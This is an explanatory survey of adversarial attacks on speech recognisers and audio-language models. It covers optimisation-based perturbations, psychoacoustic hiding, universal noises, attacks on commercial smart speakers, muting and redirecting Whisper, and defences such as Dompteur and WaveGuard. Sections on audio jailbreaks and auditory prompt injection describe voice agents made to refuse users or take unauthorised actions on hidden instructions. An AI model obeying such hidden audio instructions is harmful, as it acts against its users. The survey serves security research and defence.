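# Attacks on speech and audio-language models: the record so far, and why popular open models are studied most

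## How speech models take in sound, and what an attack on them is

Speech models are programs that take sound as input. The most common kind, the speech recogniser, turns speech into text for captions, dictation and transcripts of online meetings. An audio-language model is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that accepts sound as well as text and answers in text or speech. A user can ask it to summarise a recorded call or name the instruments in a piece of music, and some commercial versions can search the web or send email for the user.

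An attacker can make both kinds of model fail. A slight change to a recording, or a noise played in the room, can make a recogniser write a sentence nobody spoke, or write nothing. Similar methods can make an assistant refuse its user or act on instructions the user never gave. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the change itself the perturbation. Much of their work uses open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the mathematics of the attack partly explains why.

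### From the microphone to the text

Sound is a rapid rise and fall in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for speech. These measurements form a list of numbers called the waveform, which has 80,000 numbers for a five-second sentence. At this sampling rate, the waveform can represent frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, a range that covers most of the differences between speech sounds.

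Most models work on a processed version of the waveform, and *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of attacks on voice systems, describes the usual steps. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. It then regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, which imitates the ear by spacing low frequencies finely and high ones coarsely, and takes the logarithm of the energies, because perceived loudness grows much more slowly than physical intensity. Placed side by side, the frames form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Engineers fixed these steps in advance, and they imitate the ear only roughly. One class of attacks exploits this mismatch, using sounds that differ greatly to a listener but come out much the same after processing.

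A neural network called the audio encoder then compresses the spectrogram into the features that the rest of the model uses. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model from Alibaba's Qwen team whose spectrogram has 128 frequency bands and a new frame every 10 milliseconds. The encoder outputs one feature vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of sound. One second of speech therefore starts as 16,000 samples, becomes 100 frames of 128 numbers each, and leaves the encoder as about six vectors. Each vector depends on thousands of samples, so changes too small to matter individually can add up.

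A speech recogniser's last step is to produce text. DeepSpeech, an early open recogniser, gives every letter a probability in each of 50 frames a second (Carlini and Wagner, 2018, *Audio Adversarial Examples*). A decoder then searches for the most likely phrase, merging repeated letters and dropping blanks, so many different frame-by-frame strings yield the same word. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, instead has an encoder-decoder design (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026, *GhostPrefix*). It writes the transcript piece by piece, and each piece depends on the sound and on the pieces already written, so a disturbance at the start can affect all the text that follows.

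### Transcribing first, or taking in the sound directly

Developers build voice assistants in one of two ways. The older design is a pipeline in which a recogniser transcribes the speech and an ordinary language model answers the transcript. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in speech models, notes that this design is still widely used because it is modular and works with existing text models, although it discards acoustic information such as who is speaking. In an audio-language model, the language model works on the encoder's features instead of a transcript, and these features still carry the voice, tone and background sounds.

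One difference that matters to an attacker is that a pipeline produces text that a filter or a person can inspect before the language model acts on it. A direct model may expose no transcript, and Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* that spoken attacks have been particularly successful in such settings. But Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can insert a phrase that reads naturally in a pipeline's transcript, so an inspector has little reason to stop it.

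How differently the two designs behave varies by model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared audio-language models with pipelines made of Whisper and the same underlying language model, so that any difference in answers would come from the handling of sound. When sorting news stories by topic, Ultravox almost always agreed with its matched pipeline, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio differed from its pipeline more often. When judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, its chance-corrected agreement with its pipeline was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.75 for Ultravox. Billa also found that the direct models formed a literal transcript internally and relied on it for their answers.

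Direct access to the sound did not make these models more robust to noise either. With background babble as loud as the speech, Billa's stronger pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the direct models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the tasks. Babble is not designed to mislead models, so these results don't measure resistance to attack, but they are evidence against the idea that taking in the whole sound makes a model harder to confuse.

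### Three ways of joining sound to a language model

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and first replaces each with a vector of numbers. Speech is a continuous wave with no obvious division into units, as the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) notes. Developers have settled on three solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, of which nine used continuous features, three used discrete tokens and one used both.

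With continuous features, the language model takes in the encoder's vectors alongside the vectors for text, usually after a small adapter has converted the audio vectors to the form used for text. Qwen3.5-Omni works this way. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder and feeds a projection of the raw audio directly into the language model, but the values are still continuous.

Discrete tokens represent sound more like text. A separate program matches each short stretch of audio to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook and passes on only the entry's number, which the language model handles like a word in a new language. Apertus 1.5, an open model from a group of Swiss institutions, has 4,096 such codes and uses 40 per second of sound, or 2,400 per minute, according to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*. The language model contains no audio encoder, but one may process the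 sound beforehand. For example, the model in *LongCat-Next* (2026) derives its codes from the features of a Whisper encoder.

*UniAudio 2.0* (2026) describes continuous features as better for understanding sound, because rounding to a codebook loses information, and discrete tokens as more convenient for generating it. To get both advantages, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), a model from the Korean company NAVER Cloud, uses 25 continuous vectors and 25 discrete tokens for each second of audio. The vectors keep the fine detail and melody of speech, and the tokens are suited to producing a spoken reply.

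### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most of the attacks that alter a recording are attempts to solve one problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original recording, *δ* the perturbation, *f* the model and *t* the output the attacker wants. The loss *L* falls as the model comes closer to producing *t*, and *ε* caps the size of the perturbation. The attacker searches for a small change to the sound that brings the model as close as possible to producing *t*. Many papers replace the cap with a penalty, adding a multiple of ‖*δ*‖ to the loss, so that the search balances the attack's success against keeping the perturbation faint.

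That is a targeted attack. In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong output, and so raises the loss for the correct transcript instead of lowering it for a chosen one. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks were of little interest for speech, because a misspelt word hardly helps anybody. But Liu and colleagues' untargeted attack made the transcript useless, with a word error rate of 1.18, which means there were more errors than words.

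The perturbation has as many entries as the recording, so trying changes at random would not work. The attacker instead uses the gradient, a list with one number for each sample of the waveform. Each number gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that sample moved up slightly. The attacker shifts each sample slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient for the altered sound, and repeats. Developers train models the same way, except that they hold the recordings fixed and adjust the parameters. A network that trains well this way is therefore also easy to attack. The search can still get stuck, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

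This calculation requires the model's parameters because how much a layer's input affects its output depends on the weights stored in that layer. The loss depends on the output of the last layer, which depends on the layer before it, and so on back to the waveform. To find how one sample of the waveform affects the loss, one multiplies the effects along each route from the sample to the loss, then adds up the routes. Carlini and Wagner did this calculation through all of DeepSpeech, including the preparation of the spectrogram, which had given earlier researchers trouble.

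An attacker who has the model's parameters has white-box access. With black-box access, meaning without the parameters, an attacker can still estimate a gradient by altering the input, querying the model and comparing the outputs. The simplest method needs a query for each audio sample, or about 80,000 queries for a single step on a five-second clip. Better methods need far fewer, but queries cost money and a burst of them may alert the provider.

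The alternative is a surrogate model, one that the attacker can inspect and that stands in for the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes a strict version in which the attacker has full access to a public recogniser but does not use the target while preparing the sound. The attack then depends on transfer, which means working on a model other than the one it was made on. In 2020 Abdullah and colleagues found transfer extremely unlikely for sounds made with gradients, even between two copies of one recogniser trained on the same data with the same settings. That result has not held in general. Chen and colleagues have since used audio generated on their own machines to make commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft take unauthorised actions.

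Discrete tokens make gradient-based attacks harder to compute. Because sound is matched to the nearest codebook entry, a tiny change in the sound usually leaves the code the same and occasionally switches it to another. This matching step therefore provides no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, so tokenisation is not a defence on its own.

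Feng and colleagues sort attacks on audio-language models by what they manipulate: the words spoken, the manner of speaking (accent, emotion, age), the waveform, or the model's internal features. Some attacks need no gradient or knowledge of the model's parameters. For example, an attacker can voice a request as part of a story or try one accent after another.

### Where the attacker stands

A perturbation is easiest to deliver as a file, because every sample reaches the model as the attacker computed it. Carlini and Wagner assumed this case. When the sound is instead played over the air, from a loudspeaker to a microphone, echoes, background noise and the equipment alter the signal, and a perturbation that depends on exact values may stop working. Attackers allow for this by optimising over many simulated distortions at once. The drop in success rate over the air can be modest. Liu and colleagues'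 sounds put a chosen phrase into the transcripts of open recognisers in 97.6% of digital tests and 91.5% of over-the-air tests.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker is the user. In a jailbreak, the person using the model tries to make it answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. That person controls the whole input and has nobody to deceive, so it doesn't matter how strange the audio sounds. In auditory prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in audio that somebody else will give to an assistant, such as an online video or a voice in a meeting. Chen and colleagues stress that this attacker is much more constrained. The attacker controls only the audio, cannot see what the user will ask, and must account for the user hearing it. In the formula, *f* gains a second input, the user's request, and the attacker minimises the average loss over many sample requests.

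Averaging over recordings instead of requests gives a universal perturbation, which works on many recordings without being recomputed for each. Early attacks fitted the perturbation to a single recording and aligned it sample by sample with the speech. This can't work against live speech because the attacker doesn't know in advance what the speaker will say. Liu and colleagues avoid the alignment by playing one fixed sound before the speech begins.

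Success rates mean little unless the reader knows these conditions. A white-box attack fitted to one recording and delivered as a file is far easier than attacking a closed model with a universal sound played across a room.

### Three meanings of "inaudible"

News reports, and sometimes researchers, use "inaudible" for three different things. In the strict sense, the sound is outside the range of human hearing, roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz. Microphones can still pick up sound above that range, and imperfections in their electronics can turn it into ordinary frequencies in the recording. Filtering out high frequencies in software doesn't help after that, because the sound is no longer at those frequencies.

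With an imperceptible change, by contrast, the listener hears the recording clearly but cannot tell that anyone has altered it. The perturbation is at audible frequencies but goes unnoticed because it is faint, because a louder sound close to it in frequency masks it, or because it resembles something natural. Chen and colleagues, for example, shape theirs to sound like the echo of a room. Carlini and Wagner call their perturbation "nearly inaudible", but it is better described as nearly imperceptible.

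Other attacks use sounds that people hear but don't suspect. Liu and colleagues model theirs on notification tones, car horns and ventilation noise, while older attacks distorted spoken commands until people mistook them for static.

Each claim needs different evidence. Frequency measurements are mostly enough to show that a sound is outside the range of hearing, provided the loudspeaker adds no audible by-products. Showing that a change is imperceptible requires listening tests with people. Whether a noise seems harmless depends on the setting, since a car horn is unremarkable in a street but not in a bedroom.

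To describe how faint a perturbation is, papers usually give the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original sound with the power of the perturbation, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=10\,\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{sound}}}{P_{\text{perturbation}}}$$

At 30 dB the logarithm is 3, so the perturbation has a thousandth of the original's power. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the size of the swings in the waveform, so the perturbation's amplitude is the square root of a thousandth, or about 3%, of the original's. At 20 dB it would be 10%.

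The figure is an average over the clip, and it doesn't account for the ear's uneven sensitivity to different frequencies. A perturbation that is inaudible during a vowel may be audible in the pause after it. Papers also use different measures. Carlini and Wagner compare the largest sample of the perturbation with that of the recording, and write the result as a negative number. On their scale, −30 dB also means about 3%, but of the recording's peak. Speech has short peaks far above its average level, while a perturbation may stay at a steady strength, so a perturbation that is 30 dB below the speech by peak can be much less than 30 dB below it by power.

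## DeepSpeech and the first attacks on open speech recognisers

Before 2018, researchers could give speech recognisers commands that people did not understand, but only under tight restrictions. The hidden voice commands of 2016 were built from scratch, sounded like noise, and worked on an older generation of recognisers. Houdini (2017) altered existing recordings, but it could only replace a sentence with one that sounded similar, and its developers concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images. In January 2018, Carlini and Wagner, at the University of California, Berkeley, overturned that conclusion by attacking Mozilla's open version of DeepSpeech, then a state-of-the-art recogniser.

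### January 2018: any recording, any sentence

Carlini and Wagner wanted to take any recording and find a quiet change that made DeepSpeech transcribe it as any sentence they chose. They counted an attempt as a failure if even one word was misspelt.

The hard part was the loss. An image classifier gives one probability for each label, so an attacker knows which number to raise. With DeepSpeech there is no such single number, because so many frame-by-frame strings yield the same sentence. Carlini and Wagner borrowed the loss that developers use to train DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of all those strings:

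$$\Pr(t\mid y)=\sum_{\pi\in\Pi(t)}\;\prod_i y^{i}_{\pi_i},\qquad L=-\log \Pr(t\mid y)$$

*t* is the target sentence, *π* is one string that reduces to it, and the indexed *y* is the probability of that string's letter in frame *i*. The product gives the probability of one string, and the sum adds up the probabilities of all such strings, so the attacker does not have to choose in advance where in the recording each letter should fall. Carlini and Wagner began with a high limit on the perturbation's loudness, lowered it each time the search succeeded, and stopped when they could find no quieter solution.

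They tried to get each of 100 recordings transcribed as ten different wrong sentences, and every attempt succeeded. The perturbation averaged −31 dB on their peak-based scale, roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval ran from −45 to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the perturbation's peak is about 18% of the recording's. Making one example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they made ten together.

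A second loss brought the average perturbation down to −38 dB. CTC keeps strengthening letters that are already correct, which adds unnecessary perturbation, so the new loss ignored any letter that was already the most likely in its frame. But it guaranteed success only against a simple decoder that picks the most likely letter in each frame. DeepSpeech's fuller search often produced a transcript that was close to the target but didn't match it.

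The method also made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, with perturbations averaging −20 dB. Making it output no text was easier than making it output a particular sentence, and took a perturbation below −45 dB.

A little random noise, too faint to change the transcript of ordinary speech, broke these adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner could make an example that survived such noise by making the perturbation about 10 dB louder, and one that survived MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder. Their examples failed when played over the air, and they acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat. They left open whether later attacks could overcome this, and whether universal perturbations and transfer were possible for speech.

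### 2018 and 2019: hiding the change under louder sound

A cap on amplitude treats all parts of a recording alike, but people hear quiet sounds more easily in some parts than in others. A loud tone hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency, an effect called frequency masking. It also hides quieter sounds at the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds afterwards, while the ear recovers, and to a lesser degree just before the tone, which is called temporal masking. MP3 encoders calculate these effects to decide which parts of a recording to discard, and an attacker can use the same calculation to decide where to put a perturbation.

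In August 2018, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open toolkit from Johns Hopkins University, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They chose Kaldi partly because a partial analysis of an Amazon Echo's firmware suggested that the device also ran it. For each recording, they computed the level at each frequency below which a listener hears nothing, and steered the perturbation towards that level. They also searched for the stretches of the recording where the new words would fit with the least change. In one test, this cut the mismatch between the transcript and the attackers' sentence from 64% to 36% of words.

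The attack's best success rate was 98%, for speech recordings fed directly to Kaldi as files, with the perturbation allowed to exceed the hearing threshold by up to 40 dB. When the perturbation could not exceed the threshold at all, the attack still succeeded on 91 of 100 music clips but needed more rounds of optimisation.

They then tested people in a soundproofed room. Twenty-two listeners, none of them native English speakers, typed out what they heard. They got 12.59% of words wrong for the original recordings and 12.61% for the altered ones, and nobody wrote down a hidden command. So the perturbation did not make the speech harder to understand, although a listener could still notice that it sounded odd. In a second test, 27 listeners compared the quality of altered clips with the originals. They usually preferred the originals, but rated clips made with the hearing thresholds clearly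 above those made without them.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied frequency masking to Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, in March 2019. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

The first term is the ordinary attack loss. In the second, *p* is the perturbation's power at frequency *k* and *θ* is the masking threshold of the original recording, so the term penalises only the part of the perturbation above the threshold. All 1,000 of their examples worked when fed to Lingvo as files.

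Their listening test is especially useful because it included the 2018 attack. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and gave each participant one of three tasks.

| Task | Unaltered sound | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picks the original out of a pair | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
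| Judges original and altered clip identical | 85% (same clip twice) | 24% | 76% |

The first row is closest to a real attack, because the victim has no original to compare with. The difference in that row, between 23% and 19%, was not statistically significant. When people heard the new examples and the originals side by side, they could still tell them apart somewhat better than chance. By the same test, most listeners noticed the 2018 perturbation, which Carlini and Wagner had called nearly inaudible.

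Masking did not make the examples robust. When Qin and colleagues added simulated room echoes, the 2018 examples and their own masked examples all failed. Examples optimised over many simulated rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time. Examples optimised for both masking and robustness succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in them, compared with 6% for unaltered clips in the same test. Qin and colleagues did not play any of these examples through a real loudspeaker. A few months later, *Imperio* (2019) reported loudspeaker attacks on Kaldi that worked in rooms whose acoustics were unknown in advance, and even without a direct path from loudspeaker to microphone.

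### 2019: one noise for many recordings

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single noise that would make DeepSpeech mistranscribe almost any speech. They went through 5,000 recordings one after another. Whenever DeepSpeech still transcribed a recording reasonably well with the noise added, they added the smallest extra change to the noise that broke the transcript, and trimmed the noise if it grew too loud. The result was one fixed noise about nine seconds long.

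This attack was untargeted. Neekhara and colleagues counted it as successful when the edits between the original and new transcripts came to more than half the original's length, so a stray misspelling did not qualify. On recordings not used to prepare the noise, the attack succeeded 89% of the time at about −32 dB and 56% at about −42 dB. Random noise of the same strength did far less damage. They called the perturbation "quasi-imperceptible" but reported no listening test. That description is doubtful at a noise level similar to that of the 2018 attack.

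They then added the same noise to recordings for a second recogniser, based on WaveNet, which they had not used to make the noise. At about −30 dB it spoiled 63% of transcripts, compared with 88% on DeepSpeech. With quieter noise, at about −32 dB, the WaveNet figure fell to 42%. The attack therefore transferred, but it needed louder noise to work as well. Abdullah and colleagues, by contrast, found that attacks made using gradients hardly ever transfer. One likely reason for the difference is that any garbled text counts as success here, while a targeted attack has to produce one exact sentence on a model the attacker has never seen.

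### 2020: from open models to commercial devices

Smart speakers were harder to attack because their makers do not publish the models. Attackers could in principle rely on queries alone, but *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) reports in a comparison that one such attack on DeepSpeech used about 300,000 queries for a success rate below 40%.

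Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, needed only about 1,500 queries per service. They generated their chosen commands with text-to-speech, varied the speed and background noise, and sent the clips to the public transcription services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. For each service, they used the returned transcriptions to train a small local model that roughly imitated it on those commands. They paired this model with a larger open Kaldi model that had no connection to the target, and refined each attack on the two models in turn. This let them combine information about the specific target with features that good recognisers share. Because they controlled both models, they could use gradients throughout.

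The team embedded commands in songs, including commands to open a door and start navigation. The targets were Google Assistant, Google Home, Microsoft Cortana, Amazon Echo and a setup that recorded the sound and passed it to IBM's service. In October 2019 tests, the team found a working attack for 49 of 50 combinations of command and target (98%), compared with 26% when it used the open Kaldi model alone.

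For the 98% figure, a command counted as successful if the device obeyed it at least twice in up to 30 plays. For 38 of the 50 commands, the device obeyed more than a third of the time. One attack worked on an Echo from two metres, but one on Cortana reached only half a metre. The 2021 comparison lists Devil's Whisper at about 50% for files, probably because the comparison counts individual sounds, while Chen, Yuan and colleagues counted a command as a success if any of its sounds worked.

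Listeners could hear the changes. The signal-to-noise ratio was around 8 to 12 dB, so the added signal had roughly a tenth of the song's power. In an online listening test, 17.5% of responses described the clips as normal music, 66.4% reported noise and 16.1% reported talking. But few people could make out the command. Nobody recognised half of its words on first hearing, and 1.4% did on the second. When the team instead mixed a spoken command into the song, loudly enough for the attack to work about as often, those figures were 42.9% and 64.7%. Prior knowledge of the command can affect the results of any test of this kind. On the demonstration page for *Devil's Whisper*, the team warns that the commands become easier to understand once people know what they are, and suggests playing the clips to someone who has not been told.

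Examples that worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 had stopped working by July. The team suspected that Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech over music. An attacker who prepares sounds on an open model avoids this problem because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

### 2021: two defences

Early defences had a poor record. One transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the same part of the full transcript, expecting the two to differ if the recording was an adversarial example. Attackers who included the cut in their optimisation evaded it every time.

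In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accepted that attackers would always find some adversarial example, and tried to make sure that people would hear it. Some of the team had earlier used hearing thresholds to hide perturbations in attacks on Kaldi. Dompteur computes these thresholds for each recording, deletes everything below them, and discards frequencies under 200 Hz and over 7,000 Hz. When the researchers retrained Kaldi on speech processed this way, the earlier attack failed completely, because the filter removed the sounds it relied on.

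Adaptive attackers, who know the filter and optimise through it, succeeded less often as the filter deleted more of the audio. All 50 attacks succeeded at the natural hearing thresholds. When the team raised the thresholds by 9 dB, 27 succeeded, at 12 dB two did, and at 14 dB none did. At 14 dB, however, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 7.83%, compared with 5.90% for unmodified Kaldi.

Eisenhofer and colleagues reported that Dompteur forced attackers to add 24.33 dB more noise on average. That average comes from the 12 dB setting and covers only the two attacks that still worked there. At the natural thresholds, the increase was only about 5 dB. In a listening test with 355 people, the attacks on Dompteur were easy to tell from clean recordings, but that protects a user only if somebody is in the room and recognises the noise as an attack.

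*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021), from the San Diego group behind the universal perturbation, detects adversarial audio without changing the recogniser. It transcribes each recording twice, once as received and once after distorting it, and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. Mild distortion has little effect on the transcript of ordinary speech, but it changes the transcript of an adversarial example because such examples are fragile, as Carlini and Wagner noticed in 2018. In one case, DeepSpeech transcribed a recording as a command to open a malicious website, but after distortion it produced almost the original sentence.

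They tried five distortions, including lowering the sampling rate and rebuilding the sound from its mel spectrogram. Against attackers unaware of the defence, they correctly classified 98.5% to 100% of recordings for the 2018 attack and 95% to 100% for the two versions of Qin and colleagues' attack. The universal perturbation was harder to detect, with 83% to 92% classified correctly, because it garbles the original sentence rather than replacing it with a very different one.

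An adaptive attacker can add a second term to the loss, so that both the original and the distorted recording produce the target sentence. Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech with full knowledge of their own defence, WaveGuard. The attack defeated coarser rounding of the samples and simple frequency filtering at low perturbation levels. It was less effective against linear predictive coding, which reconstructs speech from a compact model of the voice, and against rebuilding the audio from its mel-spectrogram. The evidence covers one recogniser and the attacks of its day, and WaveGuard has since done poorly against newer attacks, such as instructions hidden in recordings given to an assistant.

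### What came after DeepSpeech

Attackers have since moved on to OpenAI's Whisper and to open audio-language models such as Qwen2-Audio. In 2019, Qin and colleagues had already attacked Lingvo, which has an encoder-decoder design like Whisper's, and they replaced the CTC loss with an ordinary classification loss. The same optimisation approach still worked after the change of target, and researchers were still using Carlini and Wagner's attack as a baseline in 2026.

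## Whisper: attacks that garble, mute and redirect a popular recogniser

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022 as an open-weight recogniser, and developers have since built it into video captioning, meeting notes and voice assistants. Its main novelty was the amount of training data. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports that the English-only versions learned from 438,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the multilingual versions from another 243,000 hours as well. OpenAI relied on the variety of these recordings instead of adding artificial noise, and the model copes well with background noise and unfamiliar kinds of speech.

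The first release came in five sizes, from tiny (39 million parameters) to large (1,550 million). All but the largest also have an English-only version, marked ".en". Later versions include large-v3 and large-v3-turbo.

Whisper can transcribe speech, translate it into English and identify its language. These jobs are selected with special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that stand for instructions instead of pieces of text. Before a multilingual Whisper model writes anything, its decoder receives a start token, a token for the language and a token for the task. The transcript ends when the decoder produces another special token, the end-of-text token.

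### 2022: robust to noise but not to an attacker

Olivier and Raj, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether Whisper's robustness to noise extended to perturbations designed to mislead it. They had white-box access, computed a separate perturbation for each recording, and fed the altered recordings to the model as files. In the untargeted attack, they tried to make the transcripts of 75 audiobook recordings as wrong as possible. For comparison, they added random white noise as powerful as the speech, and ran the same tests on a SpeechBrain model trained only on audiobooks.

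| Model | Word error rate, unaltered | White noise at 0 dB | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain (165 million parameters) | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny (39 million) | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base (74 million) | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small (244 million) | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium (769 million) | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
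| Whisper large (1,550 million) | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and in accuracy on clean speech. Whisper small made far fewer errors under white noise, but the two did about equally badly under attack. Olivier and Raj concluded that training on massive, varied data makes a recogniser robust to random noise but not to an adversary. Larger versions of Whisper were more robust to both, but even the large model got about a third of the words wrong when attacked at 40 dB.

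At 40 dB, the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the power of the speech. On the large model it did slightly more damage than white noise with the full power of the speech. A rough calculation explains why the gap is so wide. For a small perturbation *δ*, the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\delta$$

where *g* is the gradient. An attacker points *δ* in the same direction as *g*, so all of it counts. Random noise points in no particular direction, and with *n* samples only about 1/√*n* of its amplitude lies along the gradient. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so that fraction is about 1/283, and the noise would need some 80,000 times the power, or 49 dB more, to have the same effect. Neural networks are not linear, so the estimate is crude, but it is not far from the 40 dB or so in the table. Varied training data prepares a model for the disturbances it is likely to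 meet, and random noise almost never lands on the worst direction.

Olivier and Raj also tried to make Whisper output a chosen sentence, a command to open a malicious website. The usual Carlini and Wagner attack worked poorly, and they traced the problem to the first token of the transcript, which was especially hard to change. When they gave that token extra weight in the loss, the attack succeeded on between 53% and 100% of recordings, depending on the model. They used only 17 recordings, so 53% means nine successes, and the differences between model sizes may be due to chance. The multilingual models were harder to attack than the English-only ones, and the two largest needed louder perturbations, averaging 29.5 and 26.6 dB. Those averages seem inconsistent with the paper's rule that an attack counts as successful only above 30 dB.

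The third attack targeted the language token instead of the words. A multilingual Whisper model detects the language when the user doesn't specify it, and this simple classification is easy to attack. On Whisper medium, a perturbation at 45 dB made the model misidentify recordings as English, Tagalog or Serbian. The damage was worst for languages with little training data. For Armenian and Lithuanian, the word error rate rose above 100%, and the output was mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and false languages. For well-represented languages such as Italian, the error rate rose by between 16 and 60 percentage points.

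A universal version of this attack used one 30-second perturbation for every recording, at almost 40 dB. It raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in all the languages tested. The other attacks had to be computed separately for each recording. On Whisper medium, this took about two minutes to garble the transcript and 25 minutes to produce a chosen sentence. These attacks therefore can't be used on live speech, but they can be used on uploaded files. For example, someone could alter a hateful recording so that a platform's automatic filter receives a harmless transcript.

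As a defence, Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every input so that a finely tuned perturbation loses its effect. On Whisper base, it cut the error rate under attack at 35 dB from 90.3% to 35.6%, but almost tripled the error rate on ordinary speech, from 3.4% to 9.6%. Stronger noise raised both error rates.

### How one early token changes the whole transcript

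The attack on language detection works because everything Whisper writes depends on what comes before it. The probability of a transcript is a product of one factor per token:

$$P(y\mid x,T)=\prod_{m} P\big(y_m \mid y_1,\dots,y_{m-1},\,x,\,T\big)$$

Here *x* is the sound, *T* is the special tokens given at the start, and *yₘ* is the token written at step *m*. Each factor depends on all earlier tokens, so a change at step 1 changes the conditions for every later step.

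Suppose a speaker says in French, "La réunion commence à neuf heures" ("The meeting starts at nine o'clock"). The decoder has received the tokens for start, French and transcribe. The table shows what the decoder does in the ordinary case and under two attacks from 2024. It treats each word as one token and omits the timestamps that Whisper also writes.

| Step | No attack | Muting attack | Translation attack |
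|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | La | end of text | The |
| 2 | réunion | | meeting |
| 3 | commence | | starts |
| 4 | à | | at |
| 5 | neuf | | nine |
| 6 | heures | | o'clock |
| 7 | end of text | | end of text |

Without an attack, "La" is by far the most likely first token, and "réunion" then fits both the sound and the text so far. In the muting attack, the added sound makes the end-of-text token the most likely choice at step 1, so the software stops before the decoder writes any words, even though the speech is intact and clear. In the translation attack, the task token still specifies transcription, but the first word comes out in English. An English sentence that begins with "The" is much more likely to continue with "meeting" than with "réunion", so the text already written makes the attacker's translation more likely.

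DeepSpeech has no such weakness, because it scores the letters in each frame without regard to the letters it has already output. A short noise therefore damages mainly the speech it covers. Carlini and Wagner also made DeepSpeech output nothing, but they used a perturbation spread over the recording, whereas about half a second of sound before the speech is enough to mute Whisper.

### 2024: half a second that mutes the model

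Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a sound that Whisper would treat as the end-of-text token. Unlike "meeting" or "nine", this token has no pronunciation, so they had to find one by optimisation:

$$\max_{a}\;\prod_{j} P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x_j,\,T\big)$$

The segment *a* is 0.64 seconds long, and ⊕ means it plays before the speech instead of on top of it. The product runs over many training recordings, which makes the segment universal.

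Raina and colleagues made one segment for each of eight models, from tiny to medium, and did not test the large model. On new audiobook recordings, the segments produced an empty transcript 97.8% to 99.7% of the time, and the average transcript length fell from almost 18 words to well under one. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The segments also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers, where they muted at least 92% of clips.

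The few failures were mostly on long recordings. On Whisper tiny, the clips that were not fully muted averaged 75 words without the attack and 11 with it. Almost all the errors were missing words rather than invented ones.

Raina and colleagues then used gradients to measure how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. When the attack worked on Whisper medium, the token was about 24 times as sensitive to the added segment as to the speech. When it failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech. This supports the account that the segment and the speech compete to determine the first token, and that the segment nearly always has more influence.

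The results were less uniform when Whisper was translating. A segment made for transcription still muted the tiny model at least 94% of the time, but on the medium model it muted only 11% of French recordings and 51% of German ones. Translation uses a different task token, which seems to affect the first step more in the larger models.

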